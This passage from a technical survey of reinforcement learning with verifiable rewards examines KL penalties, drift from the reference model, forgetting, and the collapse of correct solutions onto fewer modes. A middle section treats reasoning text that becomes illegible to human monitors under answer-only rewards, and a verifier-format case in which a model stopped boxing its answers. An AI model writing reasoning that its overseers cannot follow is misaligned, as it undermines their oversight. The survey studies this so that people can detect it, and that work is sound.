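The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change in hint-following. Because the equation is an exact identity, this mainly shows that sampling can estimate the terms accurately. The equation also uses the model's probabilities after the update, so it describes a change that has already happened and doesn't explain what made those responses more likely.

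Redwood Research, an AI safety group, offers a qualitative causal model in which training favors a pattern of thinking more the more it leads to reinforced behavior. The pattern's prior likelihood also affects how common it becomes. If two patterns lead to equally rewarded behavior, the prior can determine which becomes more common, much as the reference's weights do under the natural gradient.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports verifying it across RL pipelines and models. The framework is meant to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause directly. The cause also matters for correct solutions. If a solution spreads because it is short, removing the division by length could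 help, but that would do nothing about a solution that spreads because its strategy succeeds more often.

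## How far does the model move from the reference without a penalty?

With β = 0, the objective no longer limits how far the policy moves from the reference. Reinforcement learning still usually moves a model much less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given answers. But a policy can stay close to the reference on average and still lose its rarer solutions, or write reasoning that people find hard to follow.

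### Total distance and relative weights

Let P be the reference's pass rate on a prompt and p the policy's. Write π⁺ for the policy restricted to correct responses and rescaled to sum to one, and π⁻ for the same with wrong responses. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a paper on continued training of language models, splits the total distance into

KL(π‖π_ref) = p log(p/P) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − P)) + p KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺) + (1 − p) KL(π⁻‖π_ref⁻).

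The two logarithmic terms depend only on the pass rates, and together they give the minimum movement needed to reach a pass rate of p. At p = 1 they reduce to log(1/P), or 1.61 nats in the running example. The π⁺ term measures changes in the distribution over correct responses, including changes in wording. A policy that rewords every solution but keeps each one's share of the correct responses can therefore be hundreds of nats from the reference.

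A policy can also lose most of the reference's solutions while staying close to it. Suppose the reference solves a prompt 90% of the time, uses one solution for 95% of its correct responses, and divides the other 5% among ten rare ones. A policy that always gives the common solution has lost ten of the eleven solutions but is only 0.16 nats from the reference. The conditioned reference in the running example keeps every solution, although it is ten times as far from its reference.

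Measuring the divergence in the other direction makes the loss of a rare correct solution only slightly easier to detect. If a solution's share of the correct responses falls from 1% to one in a million, KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺) rises by 0.01 nats and KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺) by 0.08, and neither change would stand out in a training log.

### Measured distances

KL figures for runs without a penalty are scarce. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, instead reports the JS divergence, which is 0 when two next-token distributions are identical and 0.69 when they don't overlap. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, which has no KL term, at every token of the trained model's responses to AIME problems. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions, and at more than 98% in a GRPO model trained under tighter constraints. SFT changed many more positions.

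The few large changes mattered a great deal. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's responses recovered the gain in accuracy, and the reverse swap removed it. On average, the changes were largest near the start of a response, where a model often commits to an approach. So a policy can match the reference at most tokens and still choose its strategies very differently. Measuring changes on the trained model's responses would also miss solutions that it no longer writes.

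*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports KL distances for two small models, measured as KL(π_ref‖π) on 100 examples. Its GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Self-SFT fine-tunes on the starting model's own correct answers, while SFT uses a larger model's answers. Each cell gives the KL distance, then the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Training | Instruction following (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) |
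|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| | Self-SFT | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| | SFT | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |
| | Self-SFT | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| | SFT | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |

In this direction of KL, raising a prompt's pass rate from 1% to 99% requires only 4.5 nats. Even with a penalty, GRPO moved the models 35 and 71 nats on Countdown, so most of the movement changed the wording or the choice of solution rather than the pass rate. Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO with β = 0, but they report only accuracy for those runs.

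Some papers measure distance in the model's weights instead. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues found that public RLVR models left 47% to 86% of their parameters practically unchanged, while most of the SFT models they examined left less than 22% unchanged. The RLVR figures may only reflect rounding. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal repeated their reinforcement learning in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision and found that performance was the same but no block of parameters stayed unchanged.

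### The claim that training stays close anyway

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that, of all the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those closest to the starting model. They attribute this to on-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it has just sampled. Such training can only reinforce responses the model already has some chance of producing, while SFT can pull it toward responses it would almost never produce.

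One study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, comparing reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty against SFT across dozens of settings. Each trained model was then tested on six unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on these benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

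One experiment compared four kinds of training on the chemistry questions to find out which part of the method mattered. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that learned only from correct responses both used the model's own samples, and both moved the model less than SFT did at the same accuracy. SimPO, which learned from correct and wrong responses written by other models, behaved like SFT. Learning from wrong responses therefore does not explain the difference.

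A toy problem tests this more precisely. A small network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so every image has five correct labels. GRPO preserved the network's earlier ability to recognize clothing better than SFT on arbitrarily chosen correct labels did, but SFT on labels drawn from the conditioned reference preserved it even better. This suggests that GRPO without a penalty stayed fairly close to the starting network but did not reach the closest fully correct policy.

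Their stronger claim, stated as a theorem, is that policy gradients converge to the closest optimal policy the model can represent. The proof treats training as alternating between restricting the current policy to its correct responses and fitting the model to the result. If the model can represent any distribution and the fit is exact, the first round already gives the conditioned reference. An actual policy-gradient step moves the model only slightly in that direction.

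The theorem also allows inexact fits if their total error is finite, but this condition is too weak. In the running example, the first restriction gives the 50/30/20 split. If the fit gives equal thirds instead, its error is only 0.07 nats, and the policy stays at equal thirds even if every later round is exact. The ordinary gradient, which ends with all the probability on A, is another counterexample. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that neural networks generally fail the theorem's assumption about the family of policies.

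Their experiments still support the weaker claim that on-policy training moves a model less than SFT on outside answers. A model that moves less can still concentrate severely on one correct answer, since always answering A puts it only 0.69 nats further from the reference than full correctness requires.

### Does distance predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues also propose that KL(π_ref‖π), measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. A quadratic fit to this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on the toy problem and 71% for the language models. KL(π‖π_ref) explained 93% on the toy problem, while distances between the weights explained 34% to 58%. Lambert's textbook presents the 96% figure as a finding across several kinds of training, but it comes from the toy problem.

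Later tests found a weaker relationship between distance from the reference and forgetting. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52 across their models and tasks, so a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation. In their table, Qwen moved 34.9 nats under GRPO on Countdown and lost less than one point on other tasks, but it moved only 3.0 nats under Self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six runs per combination. The distance a model moves on one task therefore can't be converted into an amount of forgetting on another.

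The finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting has held up better. In Chen and colleagues' runs, Llama-3.1-8B gained 60.4 points on Countdown with GRPO and lost nothing on other tasks, while with SFT it gained 25.5 points and lost 36.4 on other tasks. Removing the KL penalty (β = 0) gave similar gains and losses, except for Llama models trained on instruction following, so the penalty does not explain the lack of forgetting in most of these settings. Chen and colleagues also simulated training with simple bell-shaped distributions, and in those simulations reinforcement learning caused forgetting once the new task was far enough from the starting policy.

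*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyzes that simulation mathematically. It treats the model as a mixture of an old behavior and a new one, which can forget by giving the old behavior no weight or by distorting it. The paper proves that SFT on new data alone drives the old behavior's weight to zero, even if the model represents both behaviors perfectly. Its version of reinforcement learning recovers the correct weights, and distorts the old behavior exponentially less the further apart the two behaviors are.

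That second result assumes a target distribution that already gives the old behavior its proper share. A KL penalty can supply such a target but the plain pass rate can't, so the analysis doesn't show that training with β = 0 would keep the old behavior. Sampling is another problem in the analysis, because if a small batch happens to contain no examples of the old behavior, the update resembles training on new data alone.

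### Unbounded drift in the reasoning text

Most of these tests score answers, so they would not detect changes in how a model writes its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies these changes directly. It defines language drift as KL(H‖π), averaged over prompts, where H is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. In one example, a trained Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

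Their theorems assume a finite vocabulary, texts of limited length, and a positive probability for every text under H and every model. The reward depends only on the final answer. They model RLVR as any sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls, and SFT as any sequence whose average loss on its training distribution never rises.

Their first theorem shows that, from any starting policy, RLVR sequences can drift without limit. To prove this, they mix the starting policy with one that always writes the least human-like reasoning followed by the best answer. As the second policy's share grows, the reward never falls and the drift grows without bound. The theorem shows that the reward permits this drift, but no particular algorithm has to follow this path.

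The second theorem gives SFT a finite limit. The training distribution gives every text some probability, so the loss keeps growing as the model's probability for any text approaches zero. But the limit depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability under H and its probability under the training distribution, and that ratio could be enormous for long texts.

A KL penalty also limits movement, though in the other direction. Suppose training starts at the reference and the penalized objective J never falls. Because J starts at P and the pass rate can't exceed 1, KL(π‖π_ref) can't exceed (1 − P)/β. With P = 0.20, the limit is 20 nats at β = 0.04 and 800 nats at β = 0.001. The smaller β would leave room for extensive rewording.

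### Does limiting drift limit reward?

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem proves that for every limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher reward. They conclude that developers can't constrain drift without constraining performance. The theorem holds for their definition of drift, but it implies little about wording.

Sullivan and Koller measure drift by KL(H‖π). This is infinite for every optimal policy, however it writes, because H gives wrong answers some probability and an optimal policy gives them none. One optimal policy is H restricted to correct answers and rescaled. Everything it writes is something a person might have written, and if people solve the problem 20% of the time, its distance in the other direction, KL(π‖H), is only log(1/0.20), or 1.61 nats.

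Their measure is finite when the pass rate is just below 100%. If a policy keeps H's proportions among correct responses and among wrong ones, all of its drift comes from making fewer mistakes. That drift is 3.2 nats at a 99% pass rate and 6.9 nats at 99.99%.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a problem people rarely solve, human-like reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers, so a policy that kept that reasoning but gave correct answers would have changed what the reasoning means. But a policy can instead shift toward the rare human-like texts whose reasoning works. If people succeed once in a million attempts, this shift produces a finite divergence of 13.8 nats.

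The objection is stronger in practice. Training may never sample such a rare text, and some of the rare successes will be lucky guesses that the verifier marks correct despite bad reasoning. Less human-like reasoning might then be easier to find. Sullivan and Koller have not tested the third theorem experimentally. They cite DeepSeek's language reward, which slightly lowered performance, but *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which a similar reward restored consistent language without lowering accuracy.

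### Drift on new tasks

Sullivan and Koller expect drift mainly when a model must discover behavior it doesn't already have. They trained three base models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using DAPO and SFT with five random seeds each. To measure legibility, they gave three small instruction-tuned models part of the trained model's reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer the trained model had reached.

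A negative number in the table means readers followed the RLVR model's reasoning less well than the SFT model's. The matched comparison uses checkpoints with similar accuracy. In the last column, the readers are models trained the same way from other seeds.

| Base model | Accuracy, RLVR / SFT | Legibility, best checkpoints | Legibility, matched accuracy | Legibility to other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
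| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% / 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% / 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% / 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.56 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after its answer. Its reasoning was almost as legible as after SFT. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. This fits the hypothesis, but other differences between the models could explain it, since there was only one dataset and only one model that could already solve many of the problems.

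The comparison also favors SFT because SFT trained on worked solutions written for people. The results don't show how much the reasoning changed from the reference, because there is no legibility score for the untrained models. The experiment didn't include a KL penalty either, so it can't show whether one would have helped.

### Why wording can wander, and what monitors can do

When the verifier checks only the final answer, wording can change like any other trait it doesn't check. A phrase can become more common by chance, or because it appeared in responses that succeeded for other reasons. Wording that helps the model reach the answer will also spread, even if people can't read it.

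*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) shows the effect with answer format. Its default verifier took the boxed answer, or the last number in the response if there was no box. In two of three Qwen3-4B runs with an added length reward, the model stopped boxing its answers. Accuracy in those two runs stayed high under the default verifier but was only 16.5% and 7.7% under a strict verifier that required the box. Retraining drifting configurations with the strict verifier fixed the problem without lowering accuracy. A check on whether reasoning makes sense is much harder to write than this format check.

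This matters to people who read a model's reasoning to learn what it intends to do. Rising accuracy doesn't show them that the text is still readable, and neither does a small KL distance, since a few changed words can alter the meaning of a long response. They can test legibility during training, as Sullivan and Koller did, by checking whether an outside reader can predict the model's answer from part of its reasoning. A second model trained on the same data may not be a suitable reader, because in the Llama and Gemma runs such models followed the reasoning less well after RLVR than after SFT.

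## Do trained models keep the reference's weights among correct solutions?

A policy's total distance from its reference does not reliably show which correct solutions it still uses, so researchers sample many responses to each problem and compare the correct ones. On small tasks where a program can tell solutions apart, training usually concentrates probability on fewer solutions than the reference conditioned on correctness does. Most of these runs appear to have used no KL penalty. The evidence from ordinary mathematics problems and frontier models is less direct.

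### Measuring variety among correct responses

Many papers report pass@k, which on a single prompt depends only on the pass rate and so can't measure variety among correct solutions. The number of different correct solutions among k samples does depend on variety, but it also rises with accuracy.

In the running example, eight samples from the reference include a correct answer 83% of the time and contain 1.24 different correct answers on average. After the ordinary policy gradient raises the pass rate to 98%, these figures rise to almost 100% and 1.94, even though A's share of the correct responses grows from 50% to 84%.

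*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* avoids this problem by looking only at correct responses. Its measure, pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), is the probability that two correct responses to the same prompt belong to different solution modes:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²,

where q_c is the share of the correct probability that goes to mode c. In the example, PCMD falls from 0.62 to 0.28. To estimate it from samples, we count pairs. If six of eight responses are correct, four giving A and two giving B, then 8 of the 15 pairs differ and the estimate is 0.53. A prompt with fewer than two correct responses has no estimate.

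The conditioned reference has the same PCMD as the reference on every prompt, because both divide probability among correct solutions in the same proportions. Eliminating wrong answers therefore can't lower PCMD by itself, so if PCMD falls on a prompt, the policy has concentrated beyond the conditioned reference. A constant PCMD is weaker evidence that the policy kept the reference's weights, because a policy that swapped the shares of A and C would still have a PCMD of 0.62 but would reverse their relative weights.

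Averages over prompts need more care, since training changes which prompts have an estimate. Suppose only 30 easy prompts have two correct responses before training, with a PCMD of 0.6 each. Training then makes 70 harder prompts solvable, each with a PCMD of 0.2. The average falls from 0.60 to 0.32 even if no prompt's split among correct solutions has changed. A fair comparison uses the same prompts before and after training.

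A more direct test would take two correct responses, y₁ and y₂, and compute log[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] under the model before and after training. If the policy has kept the reference's relative weights, the two values are equal. With open models, this takes only one forward pass per response under each model. A single literature search found no study that reports these ratios for trained language models. The test would need many pairs, because the ratio between two long texts depends on their wording as well as on the solutions they use.

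### Five tasks with countable solutions

The same paper introduces ModeBench, a benchmark whose checker returns a solution mode along with the mark.

| Task | What the model must do | What counts as one solution mode | Average number of known modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | Fill in missing colors so that connected points differ | The colors chosen | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The calculation, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.5 |
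| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The four values returned | 229 |
| MathIR | Choose operations that solve a linear equation | The sequence of equations they produce | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18 |

Each task has 384 training problems and 128 test problems at each difficulty level. The prompts specify a bare answer, such as three digits for three missing colors, so ModeBench measures variety in answers and executable steps but not in written reasoning.

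The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B on the easiest level, using Dr. GRPO, GRPO and MaxRL. Each run sampled 16 responses per prompt and went through the training problems eight times, with five random seeds per setting. The paper doesn't state β for these runs. Its list of training settings has no KL term, and a penalty appears only in a separate sweep of β, so the main runs very probably used β = 0. These runs used each batch for a single update, so clipping can't have caused the results.

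For Qwen2.5-3B, PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of three objectives and five tasks. The largest change was on the Python task. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, and after Dr. GRPO it did so on as few as 22. Across tasks, GRPO and Dr. GRPO lowered average PCMD by 51% to 65% in the two larger models and by about 99% in the smallest.

Most of these averages use whichever prompts had enough correct responses at the time, so the changing set of prompts could explain part of the fall. A second evaluation rules out that explanation for graph coloring and PantryPlan by counting only problems with at least two correct responses both before and after training. It drew 64 new responses per problem at temperature 1, which samples from the policy without sharpening it. Dr. GRPO lowered PCMD in all 30 runs, across all three models and both tasks.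 This is the clearest evidence that such training concentrates a policy beyond the conditioned reference.

These problems were not in the training set, so repeated reinforcement of one answer to one prompt can't be the direct cause. The models must have learned broader preferences that carry over to new problems, perhaps for certain colors or positions in the ingredient list. The one-prompt calculations in earlier sections describe how a lead can grow, but they don't predict which preferences will carry over.

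Some of the smallest model's results reflect a wider failure. On the Python task, its Dr. GRPO runs settled on one response per prompt, whether or not it was correct. Eight responses to a prompt were nearly always all different at the start of training, but later all eight were identical in every run, and average pass@8 ended at only 34%. Only 1.5% of groups contained both correct and wrong responses, so about 46 of the 3,072 updates received any signal from the reward.

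### Frontier models

ModeBench also tested seven models through their developers' services, with eight responses per problem. Average PCMD ranged from 0.14 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These values correspond to about 1.2 and 1.5 equally common modes.

On the third level of graph coloring, all 1,024 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but 95% of pairs of responses to the same problem gave the same coloring, compared with about 19% for an even spread over the valid colorings. Even with 512 responses per problem on the Python task, the model found an average of only 3.8 modes at the first level and 1.3 at the third, out of several hundred.

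A missing KL penalty may have contributed, but we can't tell from these results. The developers haven't published their starting models and complete recipes, so there is no measurement from before training. Even DeepSeek's report on V4 omits the KL coefficient. A starting model that already favored one coloring would also keep that preference under a KL penalty of any strength, because the optimum preserves the reference's imbalances.

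Reasoning settings and prompt wording also matter. Turning off explicit reasoning raised PCMD from 0.15 to 0.36 for Grok 4.3 and from 0.29 to 0.43 for Kimi K3, but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that reasons before answering might reach the same coloring each time by always trying colors in the same order. Removing hints about the order of operations from MathIR prompts gave GPT-5.6 Sol almost one extra mode per eight correct responses.

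### Does training shrink the set of solvable problems?

A related dispute is about which problems a model can solve at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions across several model families and training algorithms, using pass@k to estimate which problems each could solve with many attempts. It concluded that every reasoning path in the trained models was already present in the base model. On some problems, the base model still had a correct path that the trained model had lost.

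Whether a correct path counts as present in the base model depends on how often we sample. In principle, even a path that the base model would sample once in a billion attempts is present. Training that raised its frequency to one in ten would still matter a great deal to a user.

A fall in pass@k also does not show that correct solutions have become less varied, since a policy can become less accurate while keeping the relative weights of all its correct responses. It does show that training has done more than remove wrong answers, because removing only those would produce the conditioned reference, which has a pass rate of 100% on every prompt that the reference can solve. A loss of variety can still lower pass@k. If one strategy comes to dominate on every problem, as in the strategy-collapse theory, problems that need a different strategy may become practically unsolvable.

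The result also depends on which model we take as the starting point. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown using PPO with no KL penalty in the policy's loss. They also analyzed a public GRPO run that started from the model's instruction-tuned version, but they don't give the run's β. The table shows results on held-out problems, in percent. Coverage is the share of a problem's valid solutions that appeared at least once in 320 responses.

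| Run | Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | Base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| | Step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| | Step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, β not given | Step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| | Step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

The PPO run raised pass@256 from 22.8% in the base model to 59.6% at step 50, but the score then fell to 38.5% by the end of the run. Comparing only the first and last models would miss this decline. Much of the early gain probably came from learning to write an answer that the checker could read, since fewer than 3% of the base model's responses were in a valid format.

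Mathematics benchmarks give mixed results. In ModeBench's additional tests, Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 on four of six benchmarks and raised it on two. The largest loss was on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where pass@32 fell from 87.5% to 76.7%. Zhou and Li found almost no change in pass@64 for SimpleRL, a public set of models trained with RLVR directly from Qwen2.5 base models. Averaged over six benchmarks, pass@64 rose from 75.4% to 76.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model and stayed at 77.4% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

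*ProRL* (2025) argued that much longer reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), which also examines a later version of ProRL, finds that such expansion is rare and that training mainly helps models finish their responses and solve problems more reliably. It rechecked problems that only the trained model had solved within a 16,000-token limit. The base model could also solve many of them, and very few of the apparent gains held up.

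Other recent work reports expansion, but in settings that differ from standard training on mathematics. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, gives it teacher guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The teacher supplied reasoning that the model might never have sampled by itself, so the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' account of ordinary RLVR.

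*KARL* (2026), which trains models to search for information over many steps, is harder to reconcile with that account. The best score among k attempts improved at every value of k after each round of training. The developers had excluded from the training set problems that the model always or never solved, but the trained model still solved some of those it had never solved before. Search tasks may leave more room for improvement because success depends on a long series of actions.

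All these figures compare models before and after training, not runs with and without a KL penalty. They also don't measure how each model divides its probability among correct solutions to the problems it can still solve.

### Where in a response the narrowing occurs

Zhou and Li's coverage figures address that question. They chose Countdown because a program can list every valid solution, including those the model never writes. After step 50 of the PPO run, coverage fell by two thirds while single-attempt accuracy rose more than fivefold. (The paper's text puts the rise at fiftyfold, which doesn't match its own results.)

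Part of that fall came from 33 problems that the model solved at step 50 but never at step 275. On the 58 problems it solved at both steps, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 73.7% and coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. If the policy had kept the relative weights it gave correct solutions at step 50, higher accuracy would have made every valid solution more common, and coverage would have increased. The policy therefore became more concentrated than the step-50 policy restricted to correct answers. We can't make the same comparison with the base model, because it gave too few correct answers to show how it weighted them.

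To find out where solutions disappeared, Zhou and Li grouped them by their first number and operation. They call each group an entrance family, so all solutions that begin with "4 ×" belong to one family. A model can fail to produce a solution from a family either by never choosing that opening or by choosing it and then making a mistake.

They tested this by writing the opening for the model, for example "Let me try: 4 *", and letting it continue. At step 275, the model reached a valid solution in the chosen family 21.2% of the time with the opening supplied and 1.8% of the time without it. Some increase is inevitable because the model no longer has to choose that family, but its success rate with a supplied opening had also risen from 11.3% at step 50. In the GRPO run, supplying the opening at the last checkpoint raised the rate from 10.4% to 18.8%.

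The PPO model could still complete some of the solutions it had stopped using. Zhou and Li identified 28 families that the model had used at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never used in 320 responses at step 275. When given the opening, it completed them 52.9% of the time, about as often as before. In a wider test of 276 families that it never chose, the completion rate was only 8.7%.

More sampling rarely recovered the missing families. Of 337 families missing from one set of 512 responses, 336 were also missing from the next 512. Asking the model to use a different method barely changed coverage. Averaging the parameters of nine of its later layers with their values at step 50 raised coverage from 11.1% to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy.

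Zhou and Li also come close to testing relative weights directly. They computed the log-probabilities of 1,530 valid program-written solutions at steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run. Between those steps, the log-probability of the part before the first operator fell by 8.5 nats on average, and that of the rest fell by 3.1. A typical solution in this set therefore became about 100,000 times less likely. If the model had kept the relative weights among correct solutions as its pass rate rose, the solution would have become more likely. Per token, the drop was 16 times as large before the first operator as after it.

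That comparison mixes the choice of solution with the choice of words, because the model may simply have stopped using the program's format. Zhou and Li identify the token with the largest loss, 7.5 nats, as the number that selects the family, but it came three positions before the operator. Qwen models read each digit as a separate token, so the digits of a two-digit number would occupy the two positions just before the operator, where the losses were only about 1 nat each. Some of the apparent change in the opening may therefore be a change in formatting. The paper also reports average shifts, not the ratios between solutions from different families.

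*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) finds that the KL divergence between trained and base models peaks at the opening tokens of a response, in line with the token comparisons in *Sparse but Critical*. Training also makes particular openings more likely. Requiring one of these openings from the start let Qwen3-4B reach the same accuracy in 100 steps as ordinary training did in 300.

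*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) let a trained model replace about 4% of the tokens in a base model's responses. The trained model changed the first word to "Alright" in all 1,920 responses of the main experiment, and its other replacements were most frequent early in the response. The edited responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's and used the word "Wait" far more often.

Neither result shows that correct solutions became less varied, since a model can begin every response with "Alright" and then use ten different methods. These papers show where base and trained models differ, while Zhou and Li supply openings to test whether the model can still complete solutions that it no longer starts.

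The cause of the narrowing is also uncertain. An opening can become less common because it succeeds less often, as in the earlier example of coordinates and triangles, or because another opening had an early lead that grew. At step 275, the model completed the 28 lost families 12.9 percentage points less often than families it had kept, but the 95% interval runs from 37.5 points less to 12.6 points more, so the data don't show which explanation is right.

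### Mathematics problems

No program can list every solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so Zhou and Li use the first calculation in a response as a rough marker of the approach. For SimpleRL, they report that the entropy of the first calculation among correct GSM8K responses fell from 0.89 nats in the base model to 0.29 after training for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.97 to 0.30 for the 14-billion-parameter one. This is equivalent to going from about 2.5 equally common first calculations to about 1.3. Since the comparison excludes wrong answers and starts from the base model, it suggests that training concentrated the responses more than conditioning the reference on correctness would. Zhou and Li don't give SimpleRL's β, so we can't attribute the change to a missing penalty.

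In one problem, the solver must work out how many cookies Henry baked last year from the number he has left. Of the base model's 59 correct responses, 10 worked backward from that final number. If training had kept that share, we would expect about 11 such responses in 64. The trained 7-billion-parameter model gave none, and 53 of its 64 responses set up the same equation. Zhou and Li chose this problem as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how common such losses are.

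Responses can also use essentially the same method after different first calculations, or different methods after the same one. Zhou and Li sampled mathematics responses at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so the figures describe the policy's usual behavior better than its full distribution.

They found much less narrowing in Olmo 3, whose recipe has no KL penalty. Before RLVR, its 7-billion-parameter model went through supervised fine-tuning and then training on pairs of better and worse responses. During RLVR, its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 50.8% to 61.3%. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 10%, from 1.27 to 1.14 nats, compared with a 30% fall for the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL model.

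This entropy includes wrong responses, and the two recipes differ in their data, starting models and much else. Zhou and Li credit Olmo 3's earlier training stages. But a varied starting model may not be enough. They fine-tuned a Countdown model on four solutions per problem and then applied GRPO, and the entropy of its responses fell to 0.085 nats. They don't report how many solutions survived.

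## Does keeping the penalty preserve those weights in practice?

At the optimum of the penalized objective, correct responses keep the reference model's relative weights for every β above zero. Changing β should therefore affect how often a trained model is correct, but not how varied its correct answers are. Few experiments have both varied β and counted distinct solutions, and in the largest of these, variety depended heavily on β.

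### ModeBench's sweep of β

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the easiest level of its benchmark, ModeBench, using Dr. GRPO with a KL penalty toward the starting model and six values of the penalty coefficient β (0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3). For comparison, it trained the model with replay, which stores one correct answer for each solution mode the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally.

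Larger values of β kept more variety but lowered pass@8. On average over three tasks, replay had a higher pass@8 than the penalty at the same level of variety, but results differed greatly between tasks, as those at β = 0.3 show.

| Task | PCMD, penalty | PCMD, replay | pass@8, penalty | pass@8, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | 0.931 | 0.557 | 82.5% | 79.7% |
| MathIR | 0.099 | 0.039 | 20.7% | 81.6% |

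The starting model already had a PCMD of 0.91 on PantryPlan, so the penalty had a lot of variety to preserve. The penalty also did better than replay on Python factors for the same reason. On graph coloring, it did worse than replay at every β.

In other tests of the same model, Dr. GRPO without a penalty ended with a PCMD of 0.000 on both tasks in the table. Across two of these runs per task, pass@8 averaged 53% on PantryPlan and 46% on MathIR. The penalty therefore seems to have helped accuracy on one task and hurt it on the other.

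The formula for the optimum can explain the loss of accuracy. At β = 0.3, the optimum multiplies the reference's odds of a correct response by exp(1/0.3), or about 28. A problem that the reference solves 10% of the time would end at 76%, but one that it solves once in a thousand attempts would end at only 2.7%, which gives a pass@8 of 20%. If the starting model solved MathIR problems about that rarely, optimizing the objective would produce the low score.

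The formula can't explain why variety depends on β. At β = 0.04, the optimum would have almost perfect accuracy and all of the reference's variety. The sweep instead showed a trade-off between the two, so at least some of its runs must have ended far from the optimum. The set of problems behind each PCMD average also changes with β, which could account for part of the trend.

In two smaller experiments described in earlier sections, a KL term preserved both rewarded groups in Nicolicioiu and colleagues' toy problem but not all the variety in Wang and colleagues' path-finding task. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the penalty only counteracts a pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning to prevent it. They attribute that pressure to the expected-return objective itself. But the natural gradient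 increases the same objective without that pressure, so the update rule matters too.

### A model that cannot represent the target

A trained model may be unable to represent the conditioned reference. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. Of the 27 possible sequences, the verifier accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The reference chooses each token based on all the earlier ones, and about 35% of its sequences are correct. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't use the first token when choosing the third.

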